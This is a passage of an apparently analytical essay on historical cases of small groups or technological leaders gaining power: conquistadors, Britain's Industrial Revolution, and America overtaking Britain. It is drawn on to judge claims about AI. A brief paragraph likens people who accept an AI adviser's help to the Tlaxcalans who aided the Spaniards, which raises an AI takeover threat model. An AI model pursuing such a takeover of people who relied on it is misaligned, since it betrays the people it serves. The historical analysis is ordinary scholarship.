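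The Portuguese, however, gained a set of ports and a share of the trade that passed them. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) observe that no European force brought down the Mughal Empire in India as Pizarro had brought down the Incas. They regard the artillery fortress as the only European military technology that proved useful everywhere in Asia, because it let the newcomers keep what they already had. In two of Kokotajlo's three cases, a few hundred men overthrew an empire, but both involved deep internal conflict and probably an epidemic. The Portuguese case involved no plague or civil war, and it did not produce an empire on land. This pattern favours keeping the caveat that Kokotajlo discarded.

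### Sharman and Hoffman on European arms

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. He rejects historians' earlier explanation for these conquests, a "military revolution" in which European states fought each other so often that they developed guns, drill and large professional armies that nobody else could match. He argues that the defining features of that revolution in Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas, which were small and often privately run.

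Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) extends the argument. As the Asian Review of Books summarises it, Europeans outside the Americas mostly held coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often because the local ruler tolerated them. The Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed huge amounts of men and money to North Africa, and lost them. Times Higher Education's review adds that the Ottomans won more often than not in North Africa and Eastern Europe, the only places where large professional European armies met a non-European enemy. Even European forts could fall, as when the Omanis took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa in 1698.

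North Africa also weakens Kokotajlo's defence of his choice of cases. He argued that he had not picked only the winners, since the Americas had just two great empires and there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. But Portugal failed in North Africa, much closer to home, and neither Portugal nor Spain managed to conquer the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo. Kokotajlo himself said in his talk that perhaps six to twelve expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes.

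Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, defends a version of the older view. He points out that Europeans already controlled 35 per cent of the world's land by 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. From the sixteenth century on, Europeans exported firearms, and Asian and Middle Eastern rulers hired European gunsmiths and military advisers. Steam gunboats and repeating rifles later enlarged a lead that, in his view, already existed.

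His explanation is that European rulers were competing in a tournament, a contest in which each spends heavily for a chance at a prize such as territory or glory. Suppose two rulers fight over a prize worth 100, each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total military effort, and a unit of effort costs him 1. Each does best to supply 25 units. If taxes are harder to raise, so that a unit costs 2, each supplies only 12.5. Gunpowder weapons were new, and they improved mainly through use, so rulers who could tax heavily and fought often learned faster, and their neighbours were close enough to copy them. Eighteenth-century India also had constant wars, and its armies quickly adopted the latest weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West.

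Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Hoffman counts training, supply, administration and even old weapons such as swords and pikes as part of "gunpowder technology", because he wants the term to cover everything that made victory more likely. Under so broad a definition, almost any European victory counts in the technology's favour. His 35 per cent figure measures land, and includes thinly settled parts of the Americas and Russian Asia where Europeans sometimes only claimed control. He also concedes that some specialists see little European superiority over the Ottomans before the late seventeenth century. Sharman's account is too narrow. It explains the Asian ports well, but "deference" does not fit Pizarro's capture and execution of Atahualpa.

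The two disagree less about the sixteenth century than it seems. Both think that Europeans needed local allies, and neither claims that Europeans could have overrun the great Asian states at that time. Hoffman's tournament mainly explains why Europeans kept improving their weapons for centuries while others copied earlier ones.

### When a few people can take over a state

A group skilled at exploiting other people's divisions can come to rule millions, and Kokotajlo is right that it does not need overwhelming technology to do so. It does need divisions to exploit, and local people who would rather fight alongside it than against it. Hoffman notes that all early modern states, including European ones, had such divisions, so this condition may not be hard to meet. A second condition is a central government worth capturing. The Spaniards had a much harder time with less hierarchical groups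 such as the nomadic Plains Indians, who had no emperor to seize or tribute system to take over, and who adopted European weapons and fought on into the nineteenth century.

The men who had the skill did not always keep the power it brought. Fellow Spaniards assassinated Pizarro, and Albuquerque's rivals at home had him demoted. The local allies fared worse in the long run. Tlaxcala received better treatment than its neighbours, but the Spaniards broke the treaties they had made during the war and asserted their rule over the whole region. In Kokotajlo's scenario of AI advisers, the people who accept the AI's help are like the Tlaxcalans, who took in the weakened Spaniards because they were useful against an enemy the Tlaxcalans already knew.

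## Britain in the Industrial Revolution, 1760–1860

People who claim that cognitive capability brings power most often cite Britain's Industrial Revolution. Between about 1760 and 1860, British manufacturers replaced hand spinning and weaving with machines, made iron with coal, and used steam to drive mills, trains and ships. In 1750 Britain was not the largest, richest or most powerful country in Europe, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr noted in *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2023). By 1860 Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people and made about a fifth of its manufactured goods. Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the broader gap that opened in these years between western Europe and countries such as China and India.

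Historians dispute every part of the simple sequence that supporters of the claim see, in which British ingenuity produced machines, machines produced wealth, and wealth paid for a navy that could force open the ports of China. The first dispute is over how much ingenuity had to do with the machines.

### Useful knowledge and skilled hands

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. His explanation rests on what he calls useful knowledge, which has two parts (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings). Propositional knowledge concerns why things behave as they do, such as a chemist's knowledge that chlorine destroys colour. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making something work, such as a bleacher's reliable recipe for whitening cloth. Inventors of earlier centuries often had a recipe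 but didn't know why it worked, so they could not easily improve it or apply it elsewhere. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he showed that innovation sustains itself only when people can explain why their innovations work.

If Mokyr is right, places with more people interested in science should have industrialised faster. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) tests this on French towns, using subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* as a measure of that interest. The *Encyclopédie* was the main reference work of the French Enlightenment and covered crafts and machinery as well as philosophy. A publisher of a cheaper edition, printed in 1777–79, secretly kept a list of the sets each bookseller bought. A set cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages, so the middle class could afford one but workers could not. Squicciarini and Voigtländer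 matched the list, which records 7,081 sets sold in France, to 193 towns with known populations in 1750. Valence had 16.3 subscriptions per thousand inhabitants, Strasbourg had 0.5, and 108 of the towns had none.

Between 1750 and 1850, towns with subscribers typically grew by about 67 per cent and towns without them by about 30 per cent. Big towns were more likely to have at least one subscriber, but the gap in growth hardly changed when Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared towns of similar size. Among towns with subscribers, those with more per head grew faster. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industry took off, the gap in growth between towns with and without subscribers was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

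Neither literacy nor total book sales predicted growth. This differs from Jones's account of modern nations, in which the average person's ability matters most. In eighteenth-century France, the knowledge of a small elite seems to have mattered more for growth, although more literate regions did have higher incomes. A survey of some 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 suggests that the elite had its effect in industries with many new inventions. In those industries, firms were more productive in places that had once had many subscribers, but in older industries they were not.

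Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not think the books themselves made towns grow. Towns with scientific societies before 1750 later had far more subscribers, so the elites were already there. Subscribers also tended to be well off, and their money could have built the factories. But towns with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, which suggests that money alone was not enough.

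Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied a similarly small group in Britain, the engineers and craftsmen who ranked just below the famous inventors. They searched biographical dictionaries and industry histories for people born between 1660 and 1830 who had made at least a small improvement to a technique. They found 758 men and one woman, Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. Of those whose education Meisenzahl and Mokyr could trace, two-thirds had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had been to university.

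James Watt depended on skilled craftsmen to build his steam engine. In 1765 he complained that his main difficulty in building engines was "always smith-work". He needed the ironmaster John Wilkinson to bore cylinders accurately, and gifted employees such as William Murdoch to get the engines working. Leonardo da Vinci had no such craftsmen, and Mokyr thinks this may be the key difference between him and Watt.

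The 759 are not a random sample, since most good mechanics left no record. They also cannot show that Britain had more such people than its rivals, because Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected no equivalent list for France. The evidence that it did is less direct. Foreign visitors praised British workmen from the 1720s on, and foreign employers paid well to hire them. Inventors also came to Britain for help. The Saxon printer Friedrich Koenig moved to London in 1806 to find workers who could build his steam-powered press.

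### The French lead in science

France had the better scientists and the better engineering schools. The École Polytechnique, founded in Paris in 1794, taught future engineers advanced mathematics, while most British engineers learned their trade from other engineers. In Mokyr's view, no English scientist of the period matched Lavoisier or Laplace. French inventors devised chlorine bleaching, food canning, the Jacquard loom and a paper-making machine, but British firms were the first to make a success of them. Around 1750, some forty years before Henry Maudslay in England, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest to hold the cutting tool steady, but nobody in France developed it further.

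A ranking of countries by their scientists in 1780 would not have identified Britain as the coming industrial leader. Some political scientists base a theory of economic leadership on the gap between inventing a technology and using it widely. Mokyr explains Britain's lead by arguing that much of the knowledge that mattered was tacit, meaning that its holders could not put it fully into words. Ironworkers, for example, learned to judge the heat of a furnace by working beside someone who already could. In his 2019 lecture *The Holy Land of Industrialism*, he attributed the lead to the quality of Britain's engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights, who built mills and their gearing.

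This is a kind of cognitive capability that mathematics exams don't measure. It also depended on a small number of people. Mokyr estimates from the 1851 census that England and Wales had about 8,000 mechanics and toolmakers at the start of the nineteenth century. He argues that if the average worker was even slightly better, there could be many more exceptional ones. On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, raising the mean by one point increases the number of people above 140 by about half.

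### Dear labour, cheap coal and distant land

Mokyr explains why British people were able to make new machines. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that people wanted to pay for them because British wages were remarkably high and energy was remarkably cheap. Machines that used capital and coal to save labour were therefore profitable in Britain sooner than elsewhere.

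Suppose a spinning machine costs 600 pence a year and saves 100 days of work a year. If spinners earn 8 pence a day, the machine saves 800 pence in wages and its owner makes a profit, but if they earn 4 pence, it saves only 400 pence and the owner loses money. Since inventing is expensive too, nobody has much reason to develop such a machine in a country where wages are low.

In an article for VoxEU, Allen compares English and Chinese pottery kilns. English potters let most of the heat from their kilns escape because coal was so cheap that saving it was not worth the expense. Chinese potters, who paid far more for fuel, built kilns that passed hot air through a series of chambers to use most of its heat. The Chinese design was more efficient, but saving fuel did not lead to mechanised factories. In Allen's view, two equally inventive countries can develop very different technologies, and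 only one of them may gain much power from its inventions.

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider challenged the wage figures. They collected thousands of records of hand spinners' earnings and output, and concluded that spinners earned too little for high wages to explain mechanisation. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that many of the records came from charity schemes and spinning schools, where women produced one to three pounds of yarn a week. The one commercial business in the same data got more than ten pounds a week from each spinner. Other records did not show how many hours spinners worked. Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner earned 8 pence a day but the typical spinner worked only 40 per cent of full time. The low earnings in the new data match those assumptions well from the 1730s on. His reply successfully defends his estimate of English wages, but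 his theory also requires that labour cost more in Britain than in France for the same amount of work.

Kenneth Pomeranz emphasised geography and empire. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was roughly as prosperous and commercial as England until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal near its towns and waterways, whereas most Chinese coal lay in the north-west, far from the Yangzi. English mines also tended to flood, which gave people a reason to build and improve steam pumps.

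The other escape was land in the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the farming. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with home-grown wool in 1830 would have taken more than 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. Skill in Manchester could not have created that land. But by then most of the cotton came from the independent United States, which sold it to anyone who could pay, so access to the land does not explain why Lancashire made better use of the cotton than its competitors.

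### Skill against other causes in the English counties

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compare these explanations by asking why some English counties industrialised and others did not. Gloucestershire dominated woollen cloth-making in the mid-eighteenth century, but by 1851 it had become a backwater and the factories were in West Yorkshire.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues describe their method for 41 counties. There was no census of skills in the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census, which recorded age and occupation. Men in their sixties in 1851 had mostly begun their apprenticeships in the 1790s. The share of these men who were mechanics or toolmakers therefore gives a rough measure of each county's mechanical skill in that decade. Kelly and colleagues compared this share with the share of men working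 in textiles in 1831.

Mechanical skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets explained about 70 per cent of the differences between counties in the share of men working in textiles. With the other factors equal, a county with 10 per cent more mechanics had about 21 per cent more of its men in textiles, and a county with 10 per cent higher wages had about 44 per cent fewer. Literacy, banks and distance from coal explained almost nothing. Mechanical skill made no difference in trades that had barely mechanised, such as shoemaking, as we would expect if skill mattered in textiles because of the machines.

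The mills may have attracted the mechanics, rather than the other way round. To check, Kelly and colleagues predicted each county's supply of mechanics from the fees that masters had charged earlier, between 1750 and 1780, to train a watchmaker. Fees should have been low where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. The link with textiles became stronger when they used these predictions.

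*The Last Crusade*, a blog review of the published article, finds the general story convincing but doubts that this check solves the problem. Whatever drew industry to a county, such as trade with the Americas, could also have drawn the master craftsmen whose competition lowered the fees. The reviewer also objects that comparing English counties cannot explain why Britain was ahead of France. If coal was cheap all over England, it would not affect which county got the mills, but it could still help explain why England got them before France did.

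The same objection applies to citing the low wages of the northern counties against Allen, because he was comparing countries. Kelly and colleagues argue against him more convincingly that English workers produced more than French ones, so their higher wages did not make their work more expensive. Coal was also more important in their results for metalworking, where being close to a coalfield mattered a great deal and the supply of mechanics did not. They suggest that coal indirectly affected textiles too, because centuries of cheap heat had allowed England to train an unusually large number of metalworkers.

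The output step therefore holds for Britain only when skill is combined with other advantages. Skilled people were necessary, and they were scarce enough elsewhere that foreigners competed for them. But they produced an industrial revolution in a country that also had coal, a large home market, a navy to protect its trade and access to American cotton.

### Kennedy's chain and the First Opium War

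The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, including handicrafts. His early figures are rough, but the changes in these shares are too large to be measurement errors.

| Year | Britain (%) | China (%) | India (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1830 | 9.5 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
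| 1900 | 18.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of total world output, which includes farming and services, rose less. Angus Maddison estimated that it grew from about 5 per cent in 1820 to 9 per cent in 1870. Writers on AI have used this rise to project how far a leader in AI might outgrow other countries.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which uses Bairoch's figures, the historian Paul Kennedy explains how such growth becomes power. New technology and better organisation make some countries grow faster than others. This shifts the economic balance between states, and eventually the military and political balance, because modern wars are expensive and richer states can pay for longer ones. During the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France, for example, Britain gave its allies some £65 million in subsidies, which helped pay for Austrian, Prussian and Russian soldiers.

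Some of Britain's military power preceded its industrial strength. The East India Company began its conquest of Bengal in 1757, when people still spun nearly all of Britain's yarn by hand, and the Royal Navy won the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, when Britain made perhaps 5 per cent of the world's manufactures. British sea power also helped to produce the skills that later strengthened the navy. Kelly and colleagues point out that the navy's orders for cannon, anchors and navigational instruments gave work to skilled metalworkers.

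Industrial wealth did not bring Britain every kind of military power. Britain made about half of the world's iron in 1860, but by Kennedy's figures its armed forces had about 350,000 men, compared with about 600,000 in France and 860,000 in Russia. For decades after 1815, British governments spent only 2 or 3 per cent of national income on the forces. They could have afforded a large continental army but chose not to have one, and they had little influence over events in central Europe.

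The First Opium War (1839–1842) is a striking case of British industry producing military power. British merchants sold Indian opium in China, against Chinese law, and used the proceeds to buy tea and silk. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and the British government sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade. China still had the largest economy in the world, several times the size of Britain's.

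One of the ships was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that a Birkenhead shipyard had built for the East India Company. It was 184 feet long but needed only about six feet of water, so it could enter rivers and channels too shallow for large warships. In January 1841, near Canton, the *Nemesis* attacked a group of Chinese war junks at anchor and blew one up with a rocket. The *Nemesis* and other steamers could also tow sailing warships against the wind and current, taking heavy guns to places where Chinese commanders had not expected them.

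In the summer of 1842 the British fleet went up the Yangzi and took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. This cut the route by which barges carried southern grain to Beijing. The Chinese government made peace within weeks. In the Treaty of Nanjing it gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

Steam was one of several reasons for the British victory. Sailing ships still carried most of the guns, many of the soldiers were Indian, and the fleet relied on bases in India that Britain had acquired before it had steamships. But without steamers the British would have found it very hard to take a battle fleet so far up the Yangzi. China had a much larger economy, but the outcome depended on how much force each side could bring to a few places on the coast and rivers, and the Chinese government could not turn its country's wealth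 into ships and guns that could stop the British fleet.

Like the Portuguese three centuries earlier, the British gained ports and a larger share of trade from the victory, but not control of the Chinese state. They did rule India, where they depended mainly on Indian soldiers and taxes, much as Cortés had depended on Tlaxcala.

### Bans on exporting skill and machines

The British government tried to keep the country's technical lead. From 1719 Parliament passed laws against recruiting skilled workers for foreign countries and against exporting machinery. By the early 1780s no skilled artisan could legally leave to practise a trade outside the king's dominions. It was also a crime to export, or prepare to export, equipment for making textiles, clocks, paper, glass and many other goods. Mokyr takes these laws as evidence that powerful people already regarded skill as a source of national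 strength.

Britain's laws against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery did not work well. John Holker, a Lancashire man who had fled to France after fighting for the Jacobites, brought skilled workers from his home county to Rouen to start a cotton industry. In 1756 the French government made him an inspector-general of manufactures and told him to recruit more. William Wilkinson, whose brother John bored the cylinders for Watt's steam engines, went to France to set up cannon foundries and blast furnaces for 60,000 livres a year. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, sailed to the United States and built a cotton mill in Rhode Island. Other people smuggled out machines, and French spies sent home regular reports.

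Because the British lead relied on tacit knowledge, it was hard to copy from documents but easy for workers to take abroad. A drawing of a furnace was of little use to someone who had never worked at one, so foreign employers had to hire British workers, who then trained others. Squicciarini and Voigtländer give the example of the Risler brothers in Alsace, who hired Job Dixon, an engineer from Manchester, to help them build machines. Their firm became the region's main supplier of spinning and weaving machinery and trained French engineers, and senior British workers gradually became rare there.

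Parliament repealed the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824. One witness told a parliamentary committee that year that 16,000 artisans had left for France in 1822 and 1823, a figure Mokyr thinks is exaggerated. The ban on exporting machinery lasted longer, partly because British industry was divided over it. Machine-makers wanted foreign customers, but many textile manufacturers did not want foreign competitors to have the same machines. The government licensed some exports from 1825, and Parliament abolished the ban in 1843.

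Individual inventors found it even harder to keep control of their inventions. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found that 40 per cent of the 759 engineers and mechanics they studied never took out a patent. Patents were expensive, and judges often sided with infringers. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, ruined himself trying to defend his patent. Samuel Crompton did not patent the spinning mule, perhaps the most productive invention of the period. Parliament eventually gave him £5,000, which he lost in business. William Aspdin made the first true Portland cement in the early 1840s, and a rival had a better product within two years. Arkwright lost his patent but still died rich, because his mills were ahead of everyone else's. On the whole, competition passed the gains on to other firms and their customers, so Britain's capability grew without any one person or company controlling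 it.

The gains were also uneven among workers. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrialising counties but by only 15 to 25 per cent in the agricultural ones, according to Kelly and colleagues. Prices rose by about half over the same period, so many labourers in the agricultural south grew poorer as Britain became the leading industrial power.

Mokyr dates Britain's technological leadership to about 1780–1880. It lasted much longer than any single firm's lead, but the export bans probably did little to prolong it. War did more to hold France back. In 1789 French incomes per person were probably not far below British ones, and French manufacturers competed well in many industries. The Revolution and the wars that followed it left France about a generation behind, largely because the British naval blockade cut it off from trade and technical knowledge.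 After 1820 French output per person grew about as fast as Britain's.

Britain lost its technical lead partly because industry came to need a different kind of knowledge. In the later nineteenth century, progress in chemicals, electricity and metals depended more on formal science, which people could learn from books and in laboratories. Countries with better universities and research institutes no longer needed to recruit craftsmen from Lancashire. British power outlasted the technical lead that had helped create it. The empire reached its greatest extent only after the First World War, some forty years after Britain's share of world manufacturing began to fall.

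## Why the United States and not Germany overtook Britain, 1870–1914

The United States replaced Britain as the leading economy, even though Germany led in chemistry. Broadberry and Irwin's *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century* found that American output per worker moved decisively ahead of Britain's in the 1890s. German chemists had worked out how to use coal tar to make colours that people had previously got from plants and insects, and in 1913 German companies made more than 85 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. Between 1901 and 1913 Germans won five Nobel prizes in chemistry, while Americans won none.

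Britain had earlier succeeded against a more scientific France, so it was already unclear whether the country with the best science gains the most. Political scientists have two rival theories about this.

### Monopoly profits or wide use

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or chemicals around 1900. According to leading-sector theory, firms in the country that pioneers such an industry face little competition until other countries learn to make the product, so they can charge high prices and grow quickly. In this theory, the gains come soon after the invention, and a few industries earn most of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who once summed up the route to world leadership as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government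 that accepts this theory should pay for research, train the most gifted scientists and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and take decades to arrive, because users first have to redesign products, factories and jobs. The country that adopts the technology most widely gets most of the gains, which are spread over many industries. By the time the gains arrive, its rivals also know about the technology, but they may have fewer people who can apply it. Ding therefore emphasises "skill infrastructure", the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

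Wide use of a technology could matter more than leadership in a new industry. If a new industry that makes up 1 per cent of an economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 1 per cent. A technology that adds only 10 per cent to productivity in half of the economy raises national output by 5 per cent. Monopoly profits on exports would add to the gain from the new industry, but they would have to be very large relative to the industry's size to make up the difference.

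### Dyes, machine tools and engineering schools

Ding attributes much of America's rise to machine tools, powered machines that cut and shape metal. American manufacturers used them to make parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. The method spread from army muskets to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. By 1907 American industry had more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry.

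The United States also produced more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany in 1912, although German firms were among the pioneers of electrical engineering. Ding argues that Americans gained more from chemistry as well. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of his book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen summarise his argument that Germany had the star scientists but American firms applied basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries.

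The number of American engineering schools rose from 6 in 1862 to 126 in 1917. This is a crude measure of skill because it doesn't show how many engineers graduated or how good they were. Germany also had respected technical colleges.

The evidence is better on how well each country's firms used what they had. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) cites estimates that an hour's work in German manufacturing produced 60 per cent as much as in American manufacturing in 1909, and only 45 per cent in 1936. Between those years, German businessmen toured American factories and tried to copy their machines and management. Slightly over half of the 1936 gap came from inefficient production, so a lack of machinery cannot have been the main reason. The American lead in efficiency was larger than average in industrial chemicals, where American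 firms had imported much of their technology.

These figures fit Ding's theory well, but they may have another explanation. American firms had to keep up with their rivals or close, while cartels protected many German firms from competition. The protected firms may have had little reason to follow their engineers' advice, even when the engineers were excellent.

### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

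American factory productivity jumped in the 1920s, about five decades after the first electric generators of the 1870s. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine) explains what happened on the factory floor in between.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

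At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, used one motor to drive 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked much as before. Other owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's factory in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, so a department could shut down without stopping the others.

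The largest gains came when owners put a motor on every machine and took the shafts down. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory faster and with less carrying back and forth. Factory buildings could also be lighter and have a single storey, because they no longer had to support heavy shafting.

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late these gains came.

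| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery (%) | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of power rose slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than between 1919 and 1929, but output per hour grew by only 12 per cent in the first decade and by 72 per cent in the second. Buying motors was evidently not enough to raise productivity much.

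David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give several reasons for the delay. Power from electric utilities became much cheaper only during the First World War. Many old factories still worked, and their owners would have lost money by replacing them. After the war and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages rose sharply. Relative to other prices, they were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This made new labour-saving factories more worthwhile, much as high wages made spinning machines profitable in Allen's account of Britain.

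Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise. We would expect such broad growth from a technology that is useful everywhere, such as electricity, but expensive labour also affected every industry, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the gain was due to electricity.

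The history of electrification supports Ding's claim that the gains from a general-purpose technology come late. But the gains from electrification came too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain, since electric motors still supplied only 5 per cent of factory power in 1899. For the years before 1914, Ding's argument has to rest mainly on machine tools.

### What the "great inventions" contributed

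The economist Robert Gordon attributes America's rapid growth in the twentieth century to a few "great inventions", which he groups into electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. Bakker and colleagues tested this by dividing the growth of American total factor productivity among 38 industries. This is the growth in output that remains after allowing for more and better-educated workers and more capital.

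Industries based on the great inventions supplied only 29 per cent of this growth between 1899 and 1909. Even that figure includes wholesale and retail trade, which benefited from the new technologies but was hardly a new industry. From 1899 to 1941, the share was about 38 per cent with trade and 21 per cent without it. Farming, construction and food processing sometimes contributed a good deal. In the published version of the study, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) add that the great inventions were less dominant than the key technologies of Britain's industrial revolution.

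This counts against leading-sector theory, because most of the growth occurred outside the new industries. It supports Ding less than it seems to, since growth can occur across many industries without one technology having caused it. Bakker and colleagues found that in the 1920s productivity sped up more in manufacturing industries that added electric motors faster, but the effect was smaller than earlier research had suggested. This effect and the growth of the electrical industries themselves together accounted for about 14 per cent of the country's productivity growth in that decade.

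Bakker and colleagues give more credit to a well-educated workforce and to competition that drove inefficient firms out of business. Education fits Ding's theory, although he stresses engineers and much of the improvement came from high schools. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Bakker and colleagues did not run a similar test for machine tools, the most important part of Ding's argument for this period.

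### Ore, population and services

America also had unusually cheap raw materials. Wright (1990), in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879-1940*, found that the most distinctive feature of American manufactured exports was how much ore, oil and other natural resources went into them, and that this increased between 1880 and 1920. In the mid-1890s, mines in the Mesabi range in Minnesota halved the price of iron ore in the United States. Irwin (2003) calculated that this lowered the price of American iron and steel exports by as much as over ten years of productivity improvements.

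Some of this advantage came from skill. *The Origins of American Resource Abundance* (David and Wright, 1996) argues that the United States owed its abundance partly to exploiting its deposits far more fully than other countries did theirs, and not only to geology. Finding and working a deposit takes geologists and mining engineers, the kind of people who matter in Ding's theory. But their skill could not substitute for the ore itself, and Britain had no iron deposit comparable to the Mesabi range.

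In his review of Ding's book, the political scientist David Kang raises the issue of population when discussing Japan's later challenge to the United States, but the point applies here too. In 1913 the United States had about 97 million people, Germany about 65 million and Britain about 45 million. With equal output per person, the American economy would still have been about 50% larger than the German one. Ding replies that his measure of power combines economic size and efficiency. Population alone cannot explain why an American worker produced more per hour, but a large home market made it easier to recover the cost of specialised machines.

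The timing of America's industrial lead is a more serious problem for Ding. Broadberry and Irwin found that output per worker in industry was already much higher in America than in Britain by 1840, long before most of the engineering schools existed. Britain stayed ahead in the economy as a whole because its services were more productive and because far more Americans worked on farms, where output per worker was low. Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, in *Changing Economic Leadership*, conclude that the United States overtook Britain earlier than the standard data suggest, which leaves even less time for the new schools to have had an effect.

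Broadberry (1998) argues in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* that both countries eventually passed Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services, and less through manufacturing. In *Market Services and the Productivity Race, 1850–2000*, he attributes the improvement in services to high-volume, low-margin methods. Ding could answer that the spread of industrial methods to services is also diffusion, but a department store has little use for a milling machine and needs good managers and clerks more than engineers. Machine tools therefore seem to explain only part of America's rise.

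### Choosing the technology afterwards

It is also unclear which technologies count as general-purpose. Scholars who apply the usual criteria have listed waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may be too short for so many separate revolutions.

Drezner objects that Ding's theory is of little use for prediction if people can identify these technologies only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs. One method is to collect the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many technical fields they belong to.

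Wei and Solingen raise a similar doubt about skills. They want Ding to specify in advance which institutions make adoption succeed, instead of inferring from a country's success that it had the right ones. Ding concedes that he does not do this, and that the institutions have varied from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. But he says their function, spreading engineering knowledge widely, has stayed the same.

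These doubts matter more because Ding's historical chapters cover only three industrial revolutions, and economic leadership changed hands in only two of them. With so few cases, a scholar who can choose both the technology and the relevant skills after the outcome is known could fit a theory to almost any result. Ding also compares a larger group of countries, but on their use of computers, which is weak evidence about Germany in 1900.

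### Competent users and leading researchers

The evidence against leading-sector theory is stronger than the evidence for Ding's particular explanation. Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated an important new industry, yet its workers produced much less per hour than American workers. The United States had more people who could put other people's inventions to use, for example by redesigning a product for machine production or rearranging a workshop around electric motors. They included engineers, managers and skilled workers. The case suggests that many competent users matter more for national wealth than a few leading researchers.

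Such a broad capability is harder for one person or firm to control than a laboratory. American industry gained from this openness. Henry Ford, for instance, publicised how his assembly lines worked, and other manufacturers soon adopted them. Germany's lead in dyes was easier to monopolise but also easier to take away. At the end of the First World War, Americans obtained German chemical patents that their government had expropriated. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no country can monopolise a general-purpose technology such as AI. Wei and Solingen, however, ask whether AI might be an exception because it can replace the workers who would otherwise have to learn to use it.

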